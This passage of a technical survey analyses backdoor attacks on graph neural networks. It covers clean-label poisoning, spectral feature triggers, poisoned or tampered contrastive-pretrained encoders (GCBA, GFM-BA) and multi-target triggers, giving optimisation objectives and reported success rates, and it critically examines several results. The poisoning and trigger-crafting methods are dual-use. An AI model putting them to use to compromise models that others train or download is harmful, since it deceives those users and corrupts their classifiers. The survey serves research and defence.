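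The same experiments confirm that DPGBA is vulnerable to Prune. On OGB-arxiv, Prune lowered DPGBA's success rate to 13.0% and Prune+LD lowered it to 6.2%, while UGBA's stayed at about 69% under both.

### False labels

GTA, UGBA and DPGBA all give the poisoned nodes false labels. In UGBA's and DPGBA's experiments, these nodes previously had no training label, so a defender has no earlier label to compare with the false one. But anyone who reads a database paper labeled "computer vision" can see the mistake. For graph classification, the structural check from Xu's dissertation would automate the detection of wrong labels.

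Clean-label attacks poison only samples that already belong to the target class, so checking the labels reveals nothing.

Keeping the original labels makes the backdoor harder to train, because the model can fit the training data without using the trigger. In the earlier example with 1,000 training graphs, a model that ignored the trigger got the roughly 25 relabelled graphs wrong. If the attacker instead adds the trigger to 50 graphs that already have the target label, a model that ignores the trigger gets all 1,000 right.

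The training loss shows how large the difference is. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a sample contributes −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the sample's label. This is also the most that the model can gain on that sample by learning the trigger:

| Poisoned sample | p without the trigger | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Member of another class, relabelled | 1% | 4.61 |
| Typical member of the target class | 99% | 0.01 |
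| Member of the target class that the model is unsure about | 40% | 0.92 |

The model can gain about 460 times as much from a relabelled sample as from a typical clean-label one. The third row shows the advantage to an attacker of picking uncertain nodes, as in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*. In this example, one uncertain node is worth about 90 typical ones.

Clean-label training also contains no examples in which the trigger conflicts with other evidence, though the attacker will use it on such examples at test time. With false labels, the trigger appears alongside evidence for another class, and the model learns to give the trigger more weight. In a clean-label attack, the trigger appears only alongside real evidence for the target class, so the model is never trained to let the trigger override evidence for a different class.

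*Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar explanation for why clean-label attacks on graph classifiers do worse than attacks with false labels. Graphs in the target class are full of harmless structural patterns that already predict the label, so the model learns less from the trigger during training. An attacker can choose graphs in which those patterns are weak or make the trigger stand out more, but a more prominent trigger is easier to detect.

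The attacker also has fewer samples to choose from. If a tenth of the nodes in OGB-arxiv have labels, about 17,000 labelled nodes are spread over 40 classes, an average of about 420 each. Poisoning 160 nodes, the number UGBA uses, in a single class of average size would put triggers on more than a third of its labelled nodes. UGBA can spread its 160 over 39 classes, so they are much less concentrated.

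Xu and Picek applied the clean-label idea to graph classification in a 2022 conference poster. Dai and colleagues cite the poster as an earlier attempt to make backdoors less noticeable. For node classification, *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (2024) uses a trigger made of node features instead of a subgraph. It compares triggers built from "maximum", "minimum" and "random" features. The maximum-feature triggers were the most effective, while the other two did about equally well in every class but one. The success rate rose with both the poisoning rate and the trigger size, but the drop in clean accuracy showed no clear trend with either.

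Larger triggers work better in most backdoor attacks, but this is more of a problem for clean-label attacks. They lack the false labels that make the model learn the trigger, and compensating with a larger trigger or more poisoned samples gives filters such as Prune and OD more to detect. An attacker could add UGBA's similarity loss or DPGBA's discriminator, but either would further restrict the trigger when training already does little to make the model learn it.

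## Can a trigger be placed in the graph's spectrum?

Filters such as Prune look for edges between dissimilar nodes, and a trigger subgraph usually adds edges. An attacker can avoid adding edges by changing only the features of existing nodes, as a spectral trigger does. The attacker breaks the features down into patterns that vary slowly or quickly from node to node, adds a small amount to one or more of those patterns, and converts the result back into ordinary features.

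### Slow and fast patterns

The patterns come from the graph Laplacian, L = D − A, where A is the adjacency matrix and D is a matrix with each node's degree on its diagonal. If x lists the value of one feature at every node, then

$$x^\top L\, x = \sum_{(i,j) \in E} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

where E is the set of edges. This sum is small when neighbours have similar values and large when they differ.

An eigenvector of L is a pattern u that L only rescales, so that Lu = λu for some number λ, called its eigenvalue. For a pattern of length 1, the eigenvalue equals the sum of squared differences across the edges. Patterns with larger eigenvalues therefore vary more quickly over the graph, so the eigenvalues act as frequencies. Together they make up the graph's spectrum.

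Three nodes in a row, 1–2–3, have the Laplacian

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and three eigenvectors:

| Eigenvalue | Pattern, before scaling to length 1 | How it varies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1) | the same everywhere |
| 1 | (1, 0, −1) | falls steadily from one end to the other |
| 3 | (1, −2, 1) | changes sign across every edge |

The graph Fourier transform measures how much of each pattern a feature contains. If the columns of U are the eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, the transform and its inverse are

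$$\hat{x} = U^\top x, \qquad x = U \hat{x}$$

Suppose the nodes have feature values 1, 2 and 3. The transform gives 3.46 for the constant pattern and −1.41 for the slow one. The fast one is 0 because the values rise steadily. An attacker now adds 0.245 to the fast component and transforms back. The fast eigenvector is (1, −2, 1)/√6, so the three features change by 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1, and become 1.1, 1.8 and 3.1. This single change to the spectrum alters the features of all three nodes.

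### Which frequencies survive message passing?

Message passing averages each node with its neighbours, which smooths out fast patterns more than slow ones. The matrix I − L/4, where I is the identity matrix, is a simple averaging filter. On the path, each end node keeps three quarters of its own value and takes a quarter of node 2's, while node 2 keeps half of its value and takes a quarter from each end. The filter multiplies an eigenvector by 1 − λ/4, which is 1, 0.75 or 0.25 for the three patterns. If the attacker adds 0.245 to one component, the changes at the three nodes are:

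| Pattern | Before averaging | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.141, 0.141, 0.141 | 0.141, 0.141, 0.141 | 0.141, 0.141, 0.141 |
| Slow | 0.173, 0, −0.173 | 0.130, 0, −0.130 | 0.097, 0, −0.097 |
| Fast | 0.1, −0.2, 0.1 | 0.025, −0.05, 0.025 | 0.006, −0.013, 0.006 |

After two steps, 56% of the slow trigger is left but only 6% of the fast one. However, the slow trigger doesn't work if node 2 is the node under attack. The slow pattern is zero there, and the changes at the two ends cancel out in every average, so the trigger never reaches it.

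The same happens around any node whose neighbours have no edges to each other. If the node has eight neighbours, the Laplacian of these nine nodes has the eigenvalues 0, 1 (seven times) and 9. All seven patterns with eigenvalue 1 are zero at the centre and sum to zero over the neighbours, so an attacker who wants to change the centre through these nine nodes alone has to use the constant pattern (eigenvalue 0) or the fastest-varying one (eigenvalue 9).

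How well a trigger stands out also depends on the clean features. Where neighbours tend to be similar, low frequencies make up most of the clean data, so a low-frequency trigger can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. *Rethinking Graph Domain Adaptation* suggests that low frequencies often carry global patterns shared across datasets, while high frequencies carry local details specific to one. A high-frequency trigger should therefore be easier to tell apart from the clean data, as long as averaging over neighbours doesn't remove too much of it.

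Real GNNs don't scale the patterns this neatly. A GCN that takes a plain average turns the fast trigger's changes of 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1 into −0.05, 0 and −0.05. After the second layer, the change at node 2 is −0.033, because the layer averages in the changes at its neighbours. Spectral GNNs learn how much to scale each frequency instead of always smoothing. *Generalization Bounds for Spectral GNNs via Fourier Domain Analysis* treats each layer of such a model as updating every frequency separately, as I − L/4 does with fixed factors. A model with learned factors could keep or even amplify a fast trigger if that lowered the training loss.

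The non-linear steps between layers also affect frequencies, as Dong, Soga and colleagues (2024) point out in *Graph Neural Networks Are More Than Filters*. If the clean features in the example are all zero, one step of I − L/4 turns the fast trigger into 0.025, −0.05 and 0.025. Setting negative values to zero then leaves 0.025, 0 and 0.025. These values average 0.017, so part of the fast pattern has become a constant one, which further averaging doesn't weaken. After the second averaging step, the values are 0.019, 0.0125 and 0.019, and the overall size of the change is about twice that in the linear case. The factors 1, 0.75 and 0.25 are therefore only a rough guide to what reaches the classifier.

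### The spectral attack

Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Effective Backdoor Attack on Graph Neural Networks in Spectral Domain*, applied this idea to backdoors. They drew on earlier attacks on image classifiers, in which a small change to a few frequencies spreads over many pixels and is hard to see. Yang and colleagues describe the graph version in their survey:

1. Build a small graph, called an ego graph, from the attributes of the nodes around the target node.
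2. Decompose it into its spectrum.
3. Add a small signal to the important frequency bands of the important features.
4. Use the altered samples to poison the training data.

The attacker presumably transforms the signal back into node features between steps 3 and 4, because the victim's model takes those as input, but the survey doesn't mention this. It also doesn't explain how the attacker decides which features and frequencies are important, or whether the ego graph keeps the original edges.

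Yang and colleagues summarize the idea behind the attack but give no datasets, attack success rates or clean accuracy. The task is also uncertain, because they list the attack under graph classification in their table but refer to a target node in the text. The table is probably wrong, since it also lists NFTA under graph classification, even though NFTA targets node classification according to its title.

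Using an ego graph keeps the computation small. Storing all the eigenvectors of OGB-arxiv would take about 229 gigabytes at eight bytes per number, while storing those of a 30-node ego graph takes about 7 kilobytes. But an ego graph's eigenvectors differ from those of the whole graph, because its outer nodes have edges to nodes outside it. The factors in the three-node example are exact only if there are no such edges.

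An attacker also has to fix the sign of each eigenvector. If (1, −2, 1) is an eigenvector, so is (−1, 2, −1), and software may return either. Adding 0.245 to the fast component could then lower node 2's feature in one poisoned sample and raise it in another, so the model would be trained on two opposite triggers. Repeated eigenvalues are a worse problem because they leave more than the sign undetermined. For the node with eight neighbours, the seven patterns with eigenvalue 1 can be any seven perpendicular vectors that span the same space, so "the third component" has no fixed meaning. An attacker can set a rule for the sign, such as making the target node's entry positive, but needs to avoid using individual components with repeated eigenvalues.

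The attack may also need more access than a subgraph trigger. In the three-node example, the attacker has to change the features of all three nodes. On a social network, the neighbours could be real users whose profiles the attacker doesn't control, whereas an attacker using UGBA only has to connect a few fake accounts to the target.

Small signals are also a poor fit for many benchmark features. Cora's features are all 0 or 1, so a simple check of the data type would reveal a value of 0.1 or −0.2, and rounding would erase it. Flipping a word from 0 to 1 is not a small change. Coordinates, however, can be changed slightly. *Invisible Backdoor Attack Against 3D Point Cloud Classifier in Graph Spectral Domain* introduces a trigger for models that classify objects from points on their surface, where the attacker can move every point. The attack uses the graph's spectrum to spread the distortion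 over the object's overall shape and its individual points, so that a person inspecting the object is less likely to notice.

### Changing the edges to suit the trigger

NFTA, by Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), also puts the trigger in node features. According to Yang and colleagues, the attack uses a mask on the node features to derive the trigger, then changes edges to make the features of the poisoned graph as smooth as possible. The aim is to interfere less with what the model learns from clean data.

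The survey doesn't define smoothness, but the usual measure is the sum of squared differences from the start of this section. Written in terms of frequencies, it is

$$x^\top L\, x = \sum_k \lambda_k\, \hat{x}_k^2$$

so it penalises each component in proportion to its eigenvalue. In the three-node example, the clean features have a sum of 2, and the fast trigger raises it to 2.18. An attacker who wants a smoother graph could delete the edge between nodes 2 and 3, whose values are now 1.8 and 3.1. That removes 1.69 from the sum and leaves 0.49. Deleting every edge would bring it to zero, so a practical attack has to limit the number of changes.

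Zhao and colleagues therefore change x to suit the graph, while NFTA changes L to suit the features. NFTA should leave fewer dissimilar edges for a filter like Prune to find. But the attacker has to edit connections, including existing ones if the attack deletes edges, which ABARC also requires. The survey gives no success rates or clean accuracy for NFTA either, so it doesn't show which approach works better.

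### Is a spectral trigger a new kind of trigger?

Mathematically, a spectral trigger is a feature trigger written in different coordinates. The graph Fourier transform is invertible, so every change to the features corresponds to exactly one change to the spectrum. For example, adding 0.245 to node 2 alone adds 0.141 to the constant component, nothing to the slow one and −0.2 to the fast one. An attacker can therefore make any change that a spectral attack makes by editing the features directly, without using the Laplacian. ABARC, by Dong and colleagues, plants a backdoor in graph classifiers this way, by changing features alone.

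The spectrum does change which triggers are easy to describe. A trigger that uses one frequency can be described in the spectrum by a single number, even though it usually changes many nodes. A trigger on one node usually involves many frequencies. A spectral rule also adapts to the graph without a trained generator. For example, adding 0.245 to the highest-frequency component of the three-node path changes the middle node by 0.2 and each end by 0.1 in the opposite direction. When the centre has eight neighbours instead of two, the same rule changes the centre by 0.231 and each neighbour by 0.029.

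The distinction may matter little to a defender. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) finds that effective subgraph and feature triggers both make nodes less consistent with their neighbourhoods. A fast spectral trigger does this too. In the clean path, node 2's value of 2 equals its neighbours' average, but with the trigger its value is 1.8 and their average is 2.1. A constant trigger raises every value in the ego graph equally, which avoids a mismatch inside the ego graph but creates one at the edges leading out of it.

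A defender can also work in the spectrum, as Yang, Doan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Graph spectral purification for backdoor defence in graph neural networks*. In the three-node example, deleting the fast component would restore the clean features exactly, because those features had no fast component. Real features usually have one, so the same deletion could remove useful information along with the trigger.

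Other feature triggers already have high success rates, so a high rate for a spectral trigger wouldn't show that frequency matters. BAFT, the attack that Chen, Bin and Zhao introduce in *Stealthy graph backdoor attack based on feature trigger*, reached success rates of 83% on Polblogs (a network of political blogs), 89% on Cora and 87% on CiteSeer without lowering clean accuracy. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*, report a 100% success rate against GraphSAGE, with a drop in clean accuracy of at most 0.5%.

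A better test would keep the size of the feature changes fixed and vary only their frequency. An experimenter could train a model on the fast trigger and then shuffle the changes among the nodes at test time. On the path, this might turn 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1 into −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which puts three quarters of the squared change in the slow component. Because shuffling can also alter the size of the change at the target node, the experimenter would shuffle only the neighbours' changes, using larger ego graphs where those changes differ. If the attack worked equally well after shuffling, the model would have learned to react to altered features, whatever their frequency. If the success rate fell, and was also lower for a new model trained on the shuffled trigger, the choice of frequency would account for part of the attack's success.

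## How does a backdoor get into a model trained by graph contrastive learning?

Most of the attacks described so far target classifiers trained directly on labelled data. Labels are expensive, so many practitioners first train an encoder, a GNN that outputs embeddings instead of labels, on a large unlabelled graph. Graph contrastive learning is one way to do this. Sui, Zhang and colleagues point out in *GDetox* that this pre-training takes a lot of time and computation, so many users download an encoder that someone else has trained. That gives an attacker a chance to tamper with the data or the encoder before the user has labelled anything.

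### Training without labels

At each training step, the learner makes two altered copies of the graph, called views, usually by deleting random edges and blanking random features. The encoder then computes an embedding for every node in both views. If u_i and u_i′ are the embeddings of node i in the two views, a common choice of loss, InfoNCE, is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(u_i,\, u_i')/\tau}}{e^{\,\text{sim}(u_i,\, u_i')/\tau} + \sum_{k \neq i} e^{\,\text{sim}(u_i,\, u_k')/\tau}}$$

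where sim is a similarity measure such as the cosine and τ is a constant called the temperature. The loss falls when the two embeddings of the same node become more similar, and when embeddings of different nodes become less similar.

Suppose τ is 0.5, a node's two embeddings have a similarity of 0.9, and two other nodes each have a similarity of 0.1 to that node. The loss is 0.34. If the node's two embeddings also had a similarity of 0.1, the encoder couldn't distinguish the node from the others, and the loss would be 1.10.

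After pre-training, the user typically freezes the encoder and trains a small classifier on its embeddings of a few labelled nodes. The classifier reaches 81.6% accuracy on Cora when the encoder is pre-trained with GRACE, which uses this loss.

### What replaces the false label

The contrastive loss uses no labels, so changing the labels in the pre-training data has no effect on the encoder. The user adds labels later, which the attacker usually doesn't control. The attacker instead has to make the encoder give triggered nodes nearly the same embeddings as clean nodes of the target class, as GTA does when the user's classifier is unknown.

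Suppose an encoder averages three features over a node and its neighbours, then outputs the averages of features 1 and 2. Feature 1 counts words typical of class A, and feature 2 counts words typical of class B. Feature 3 records a rare word that no clean node contains, and it doesn't affect the output. Clean embeddings cluster around (1, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B, and the user's classifier assigns each node to the class whose centre is closer in direction to the node's embedding.

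The attacker wants to move a class A node into class B. The node and its two neighbours all have features (1, 0, 0), so its embedding is (1, 0). If the attacker attaches a node with the rare word, (0, 0, 1), the embedding becomes (0.75, 0), which still points towards class A. There are two ways to get it to class B:

- The attacker changes the encoder so that feature 3 adds eight times its average to the second output. The same trigger then gives (0.75, 2), which is 21 degrees from the direction of class B and 69 from that of class A. Clean nodes keep their embeddings because none of them contains the rare word.
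- The attacker leaves the encoder alone and attaches a node full of class B words, (0, 6, 0). The embedding becomes (0.75, 1.5), which is 27 degrees from the direction of class B.

In both cases the classifier outputs B, though the user trained it only on clean nodes with correct labels. The attacker who can change the encoder needs a much smaller trigger.

### The three GCBA attacks

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced GCBA in *Graph Contrastive Backdoor Attacks*, and they describe it as the first backdoor attack on graph contrastive learning. They divide the pipeline into data collection, training, publishing and inference, and propose three attacks, none of which interferes with the training run itself. In all three, the trigger is a single new node linked to the node under attack.

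| | Poisoning | Crafting | Natural backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | Data collection | After training, before the user gets the encoder | When the encoder is in use |
| What the attacker needs | The dataset, and nodes known to belong to the target class | The encoder, some unlabelled nodes and a few from the target class | The same as for crafting |
| What the attacker changes | The pre-training graph | The encoder's weights | Only the inputs to be misclassified |
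| Features altered on the trigger node | Up to 30% | Up to 1% | Up to 15% |

In the GCBA attack, the trigger node starts as a copy of a real node, and the attacker flips some of its features between 0 and 1. Gradient descent can't handle such flips directly, so GCBA gives every feature a flip probability p and replaces its starting value δ₀ with δ₀ + (1 − 2δ₀)p. If the features record which words appear in a document, a flip probability of 0.9 gives an absent word the value 0.9 and a present word the value 0.1. During optimisation, GCBA pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1 and keeps only the largest, up to the number of flips allowed.

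The attacker poisons the graph by attaching the trigger to 10% of the nodes in the target class, then publishes it. For a Cora class of average size, that is about 39 nodes. To choose the trigger's features, the attacker trains a surrogate encoder on the poisoned graph, adjusting the encoder and the features together to lower the contrastive loss. The attacker doesn't need to know which contrastive method the victim uses, but does need to get poisoned data into the training set. Song and colleagues think this is often infeasible because many companies keep their pre-training data and process private.

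**Crafting.** The attacker fine-tunes a clean encoder f into a backdoored encoder f′ and optimises the trigger δ at the same time, by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{sim}\left(f'(v \oplus \delta),\, f'(v_t)\right)\right] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\text{sim}\left(f'(v),\, f(v)\right)\right]$$

Here v ⊕ δ is a node with the trigger attached and v_t is a node of the target class. The first term moves triggered nodes towards the target class, and the second keeps clean embeddings close to the originals.

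In a **natural backdoor**, the attacker keeps only the first term and optimises only the trigger. This suits an attacker who can't alter the encoder, for instance because users verify the file's checksum.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested the attacks on citation networks (Cora, CiteSeer and DBLP) and social networks (BlogCatalog and Flickr). The table gives the attack success rate with GRACE, followed by the clean accuracy drop in percentage points:

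| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Poisoning | Crafting | Natural backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.6% | 96.2% / 0.2 | 96.3% / 8.8 | 98.5% / none |
| CiteSeer | 65.8% | 94.6% / 0.2 | 97.3% / 5.5 | 97.2% / none |
| DBLP | 81.8% | 95.3% / 0.0 | 100% / −3.1 | 98.6% / none |
| BlogCatalog | 76.1% | 100% / −0.8 | 86.5% / 0.5 | 86.5% / none |
| Flickr | 47.6% | 97.4% / 0.6 | 100% / 1.6 | 100% / none |

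The attacks also worked against two other contrastive methods, GCA and CCA-SSG. Across all three methods and five datasets, success rates averaged 94% for poisoning, 95% for crafting and 92% for natural backdoors. Poisoning was least successful against CCA-SSG, with a 73% success rate on Cora.

Crafting lowered accuracy on Cora by about 9 points with every method. A user who knows what accuracy to expect would probably notice this drop. The drop was smaller when the attacker fine-tuned on fewer nodes, and the success rate was still above 80% with a tenth of the default number.

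A single trigger node has to outweigh all the target node's real neighbours. On BlogCatalog, a natural backdoor succeeded on 91% of nodes with 40 to 49 neighbours. The large budget helps explain this rate, since 15% of BlogCatalog's 8,189 features is more than 1,200 keywords. At a budget of 4%, the rate fell to 57%.

The poisoning trigger is also conspicuous on Cora, where it can contain over 400 words, far more than a typical paper. Counting the words in each paper would reveal the injected node, although Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that users will find a single such node hard to spot.

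### How many of the successes come from a backdoor?

GCBA's success rate includes nodes that a clean classifier would already give the target label. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore also report a flipping rate, which excludes those nodes. The two rates are close on most datasets, but for poisoning on DBLP with GRACE, the success rate is 95.3% and the flipping rate is 73.3%. This could happen if 70 of 85 test nodes already had the target label and the attack flipped 11 of the other 15. In the same setting, a baseline that used an unaltered real node as the trigger had a success rate of 88.2% and a flipping rate of zero.

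With GRACE, the poisoning attack's optimised trigger had an average flipping rate of 92% over the five datasets. A node with randomly altered features reached 73% as the trigger, and an unaltered real node reached 8%. Most of the attack's success therefore comes from altering many features, even when the attacker picks them at random.

The natural backdoor doesn't implant anything in the model, so it is an evasion attack, although one trigger works on most nodes and the attacker doesn't have to optimise a new one for each. Its high success rates make the crafting results harder to interpret, because they show that a trigger can work without any change to the encoder. The crafting trigger is much smaller than the natural one, so the modified encoder probably matters, but testing the same trigger on the original encoder would show how much.

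The evidence that GCBA works on other architectures is weaker than it looks. The GAT results cover three attacks and three contrastive methods, and for three of those nine combinations, every figure is identical to the one in the main results, probably because of a copying error.

### Do the random alterations destroy the trigger?

One edge connects the trigger node to its target, and contrastive training deletes edges at random. If each view loses 30% of its edges, the trigger is present in both views 49% of the time, in only one view 42% of the time, and in neither 9% of the time. A larger trigger is less likely to survive intact. With three nodes and four edges, including the one to its target, it would do so in both views only about 6% of the time.

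Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that the deletions help the attacker. When the trigger is in only one view of a target-class node, the loss pulls the triggered embedding towards the clean one, as the attacker wants. They tested this by controlling when the edge was deleted, apparently on Cora with GRACE:

| Edge to the trigger node during training | Success rate | Flipping rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from both views | 7.4% | 0.0% |
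| Present in one view only | 81.2% | 78.0% |
| Present in both views | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted at random, as usual | 96.2% | 95.7% |

The encoder clearly has to be trained on data that contains the trigger, and the attack works best when the trigger's edge is never deleted. Random deletion therefore weakens the backdoor slightly, and the backdoor doesn't depend on cases where the edge appears in only one view.

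This makes sense because an encoder can satisfy the loss perfectly by ignoring a trigger that is in only one view, and such an encoder would not be backdoored. When the trigger is in both views, the encoder can use it to match them, so recognising the trigger helps lower the loss. The one-view case may still reach 81% because a node with hundreds of extra words is hard to ignore. The encoder has to place the triggered node somewhere, and during training only a position near the target class lowers the loss.

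### When the attacker doesn't know the labels

All three GCBA attacks need examples of the target class, so the attacker must know in advance what the user will classify. *Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning* (2024) raises this problem and adapts GCBA to work without labels. The adapted versions cluster the clean embeddings and use one cluster centre as the target, either a random one or the one farthest from the others. The same paper proposes CrossBA, which also needs no labels. These attacks can send triggered nodes to a consistent part of the embedding space, but the attacker can't choose which label the user's classifier will give them.

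Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models*, try to give the attacker that choice. Their attack, GFM-BA, targets encoders pre-trained on several graphs for use on new ones, and works as follows:

1. Compute embeddings for the pre-training nodes and select a set of them, called prototypes, that are far apart. Each new prototype is the embedding farthest from those already selected.
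2. Train a generator that takes in a node's features and a prototype, and outputs a three-node trigger that moves the node's embedding towards that prototype.
3. Once the user's classifier is running, try triggers for different prototypes on a few nodes and see which labels come back.
4. Use the prototype that produces the desired label.

Spreading out the prototypes makes it more likely that at least one falls in each class. If the classifier gave each prototype one of seven labels at random, a particular label would appear among ten prototypes 79% of the time and among twenty 95% of the time.

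Luo and colleagues tested two goals: sending all triggered nodes to any one label, and sending them to a label that the attacker chooses. These are the success rates on GCOPE, an encoder with contrastive pre-training:

| Dataset | Classes | CrossBA, any label | CrossBA, chosen label | GFM-BA, any label | GFM-BA, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 100% | 14.3% | 100% | 90.4% |
| CiteSeer | 6 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% | 89.1% |
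| PubMed | 3 | 100% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Photo | 8 | 74.0% | 9.3% | 93.2% | 84.5% |
| Computers | 10 | 79.8% | 8.0% | 94.4% | 78.5% |

CrossBA's rate for a chosen label is always its rate for any label divided by the number of classes, so it mostly reflects the chance that the attacker happens to want the label that CrossBA produces. GFM-BA's rates are more informative, and on two other encoders they were between 93% and 100%.

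The attacker therefore no longer needs to know the labels in advance, but now needs access to the deployed classifier's output. Luo and colleagues suggest that public rankings or product recommendations could provide it. Those would often reveal the label only indirectly, and the trial triggers could attract attention.

Like GCBA's natural backdoor, GFM-BA leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. In its threat model, the attacker controls pre-training and releases a compromised encoder, but someone with only a copy of a clean encoder and suitable graphs could also run the attack.

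Users who fine-tune the encoder may weaken the trigger's effect. To prevent this, GFM-BA estimates which weights are most likely to change, varies them at random while training the generator, and favours triggers that still work despite the changes. After fine-tuning, its success rate in the any-label tests fell by 0.6 to 4 points, compared with 0.6 to 9.4 for CrossBA. The advantage is modest, and in one of the six comparisons CrossBA's success rate fell less.

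### When labels matter again

False labels can still help an attacker if the victim uses the same poisoned graph for both pre-training and the classifier, because the classifier is trained on labels even though the encoder isn't. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the trigger moves nodes to (−1, −1), far from both classes. A classifier trained on poisoned nodes labeled B can learn to assign this region to B, so the trigger no longer has to make nodes resemble clean class B nodes.

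*Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* finds that triggers designed for supervised training often transfer poorly to contrastive learning. On PubMed, GTA's success rate was 89% against a supervised GCN but 31.5% against GRACE, a contrastive method. The paper's own attack, CP-GBA, averaged a 91% success rate against contrastive models on Cora, with a clean accuracy of 76%. Part of its advantage may come from optimising its triggers on a surrogate encoder already pre-trained on Cora with GRACE.

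In the full comparison on PubMed, the GTA and random-subgraph baselines have a 100% success rate against contrastive victims, but clean accuracy is 20%, compared with 84% without an attack. A model that gave every node the target label could produce the same figures, so they aren't evidence of a working backdoor. GTA's 100% also conflicts with its 31.5% against GRACE, since the 100% is supposed to be an average that includes GRACE. On Facebook, UGBA reached an 84% success rate against contrastive victims with normal clean accuracy, so a trigger designed for supervised training can sometimes work against contrastive learning too.

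## Which label targets are possible, and how far did the first multi-label schemes get?

GFM-BA is unusual because it can send a triggered node to whichever label the attacker wants. Most of the attacks described so far fix one target label before training, so an attacker who later wants a different label has to poison another model. A backdoor with several targets avoids this, but the victim's model has to learn several rules at once.

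### Six kinds of rule

Suppose a model sorts inputs into classes A, B and C and classifies all clean inputs correctly. The table shows its output for a triggered input of each class if the attack works perfectly:

| Attack | Trigger on the input | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, from A to B | T | B | B | C |
| All-to-one | T | B | B | B |
| One-to-N, with N = 2 | T₁ | B | B | B |
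| | T₂ | C | C | C |
| N-to-one, with N = 2 | T₁ or T₂ alone | A | B | C |
| | T₁ and T₂ together | B | B | B |
| One-to-all | T₁ | A | A | A |
| | T₂ | B | B | B |
| | T₃ | C | C | C |
| All-to-all | T | B | C | A |

In an all-to-one attack, the model only has to detect the trigger and can ignore the rest of the input. In a one-to-N attack, it has to distinguish between triggers. In an all-to-all attack, it has to recognise both the trigger and the original class, so the trigger must not mask the original features. One-to-one attacks also depend on the original class, because triggered inputs from outside the source class should keep their labels.

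The amount of poisoned data can also differ between label targets. Krait, a method by Song and colleagues, attacks graph prompt tuning, which adapts a pre-trained GNN to a new task by attaching small learned subgraphs to its inputs. In its best cases, Krait reached a 100% attack success rate with 2 poisoned nodes for a one-to-one attack and 22 for an all-to-one attack.

### The same names for different things

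Papers don't use these names consistently. In their preliminary experiments, Song and colleagues run one-to-one attacks with a specific victim class and target class, as in the table. Xu and Picek's 2023 conference poster, *Multi-target & Multi-trigger Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, uses "One-to-One" for any attack with one trigger and one target, including all-to-one attacks.

The term "single-target" is more confusing. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022), which is not about graphs, uses it for both all-to-one attacks and attacks that send class i to class i+1, because any given input can reach only one wrong label. But if the second kind of attack covers every class, it is all-to-all, and its trigger can produce every label the model has.

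"Multiple triggers" can mean that the attacker needs all of them together or that each one works alone. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* uses the second meaning and distinguishes it from N-to-one attacks. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* describes multi-target attacks as several trigger-to-target pairs planted at the same time, which matches one-to-N in the table.

### Reaching every label without changing the model

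In *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* (2022), Chen, Peng and colleagues describe an early multi-label attack that involves no poisoning. They assume that the attacker can read the weights of a trained GCN but can't change them. The trigger is one new node, which the attacker links to the node under attack. The new node's features start at 0, and the attacker sets q of them to 1, choosing a different set for each target label.

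They leave the weights unchanged partly because retraining a model to hold backdoors for several labels can lower its accuracy. Separate triggers for an unchanged model can't interfere with each other or with clean inputs.

Their simplest method, LGCB, ignores the non-linear steps between the GCN's layers. The weight matrices then multiply together into a single matrix, which shows how strongly each feature counts towards each class. If w̃_c is the column for class c, the method computes

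$$\delta_t = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \left(\tilde{w}_c - \tilde{w}_t\right)$$

for target label t and K classes, and picks the q features with the lowest values.

Suppose a word has weights of 0.2, 0.8 and −0.1 for classes A, B and C. Its value is 0.3 for target A, −1.5 for target B and 1.2 for target C. LGCB would therefore use the word in a trigger for B but probably not in triggers for A or C. Since the calculation doesn't involve the node under attack or the rest of the graph, LGCB can use the same trigger for every node. The attacker can produce a trigger for another label by repeating the calculation with a different t.

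The target has to beat every other class, but the sum can look excellent even when one class is ahead of it. A word with weights of 1.0 for A, 0.9 for B and −2.0 for a third class has a value of −2.8 for target B, although it supports A slightly more than B.

Chen, Peng and colleagues also adapted three evasion attacks that use gradients. The most successful, GB-FGSM, adds one feature at a time and recomputes the gradient after each addition. Its success rates against a two-layer GCN were:

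| Dataset | Classes | Features set to 1 | Hardest label | Easiest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlogCatalog | 6 | 200 | 83% | 95% |
| BlogCatalog | 6 | 400 | 94% | 99% |
| Flickr | 9 | 50 | 90% | 97% |
| Flickr | 9 | 200 | 98% | 100% |
| Cora | 7 | 50 | 68% | 97% |
| Cora | 7 | 200 | 96% | 100% |
| PubMed | 3 | 1 | 71% | 89% |
| PubMed | 3 | 30 | 100% | 100% |

(This Flickr network has 7,575 nodes. It is not the seven-class network of 89,250 nodes on which later papers test UGBA.)

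LGCB was at most about 3 points behind, even though it uses only the weights. With a large enough budget, the attacks could reach every label in every dataset. These budgets are large, though, since 200 words is about eleven times as many as a typical Cora paper contains.

### Is it a backdoor?

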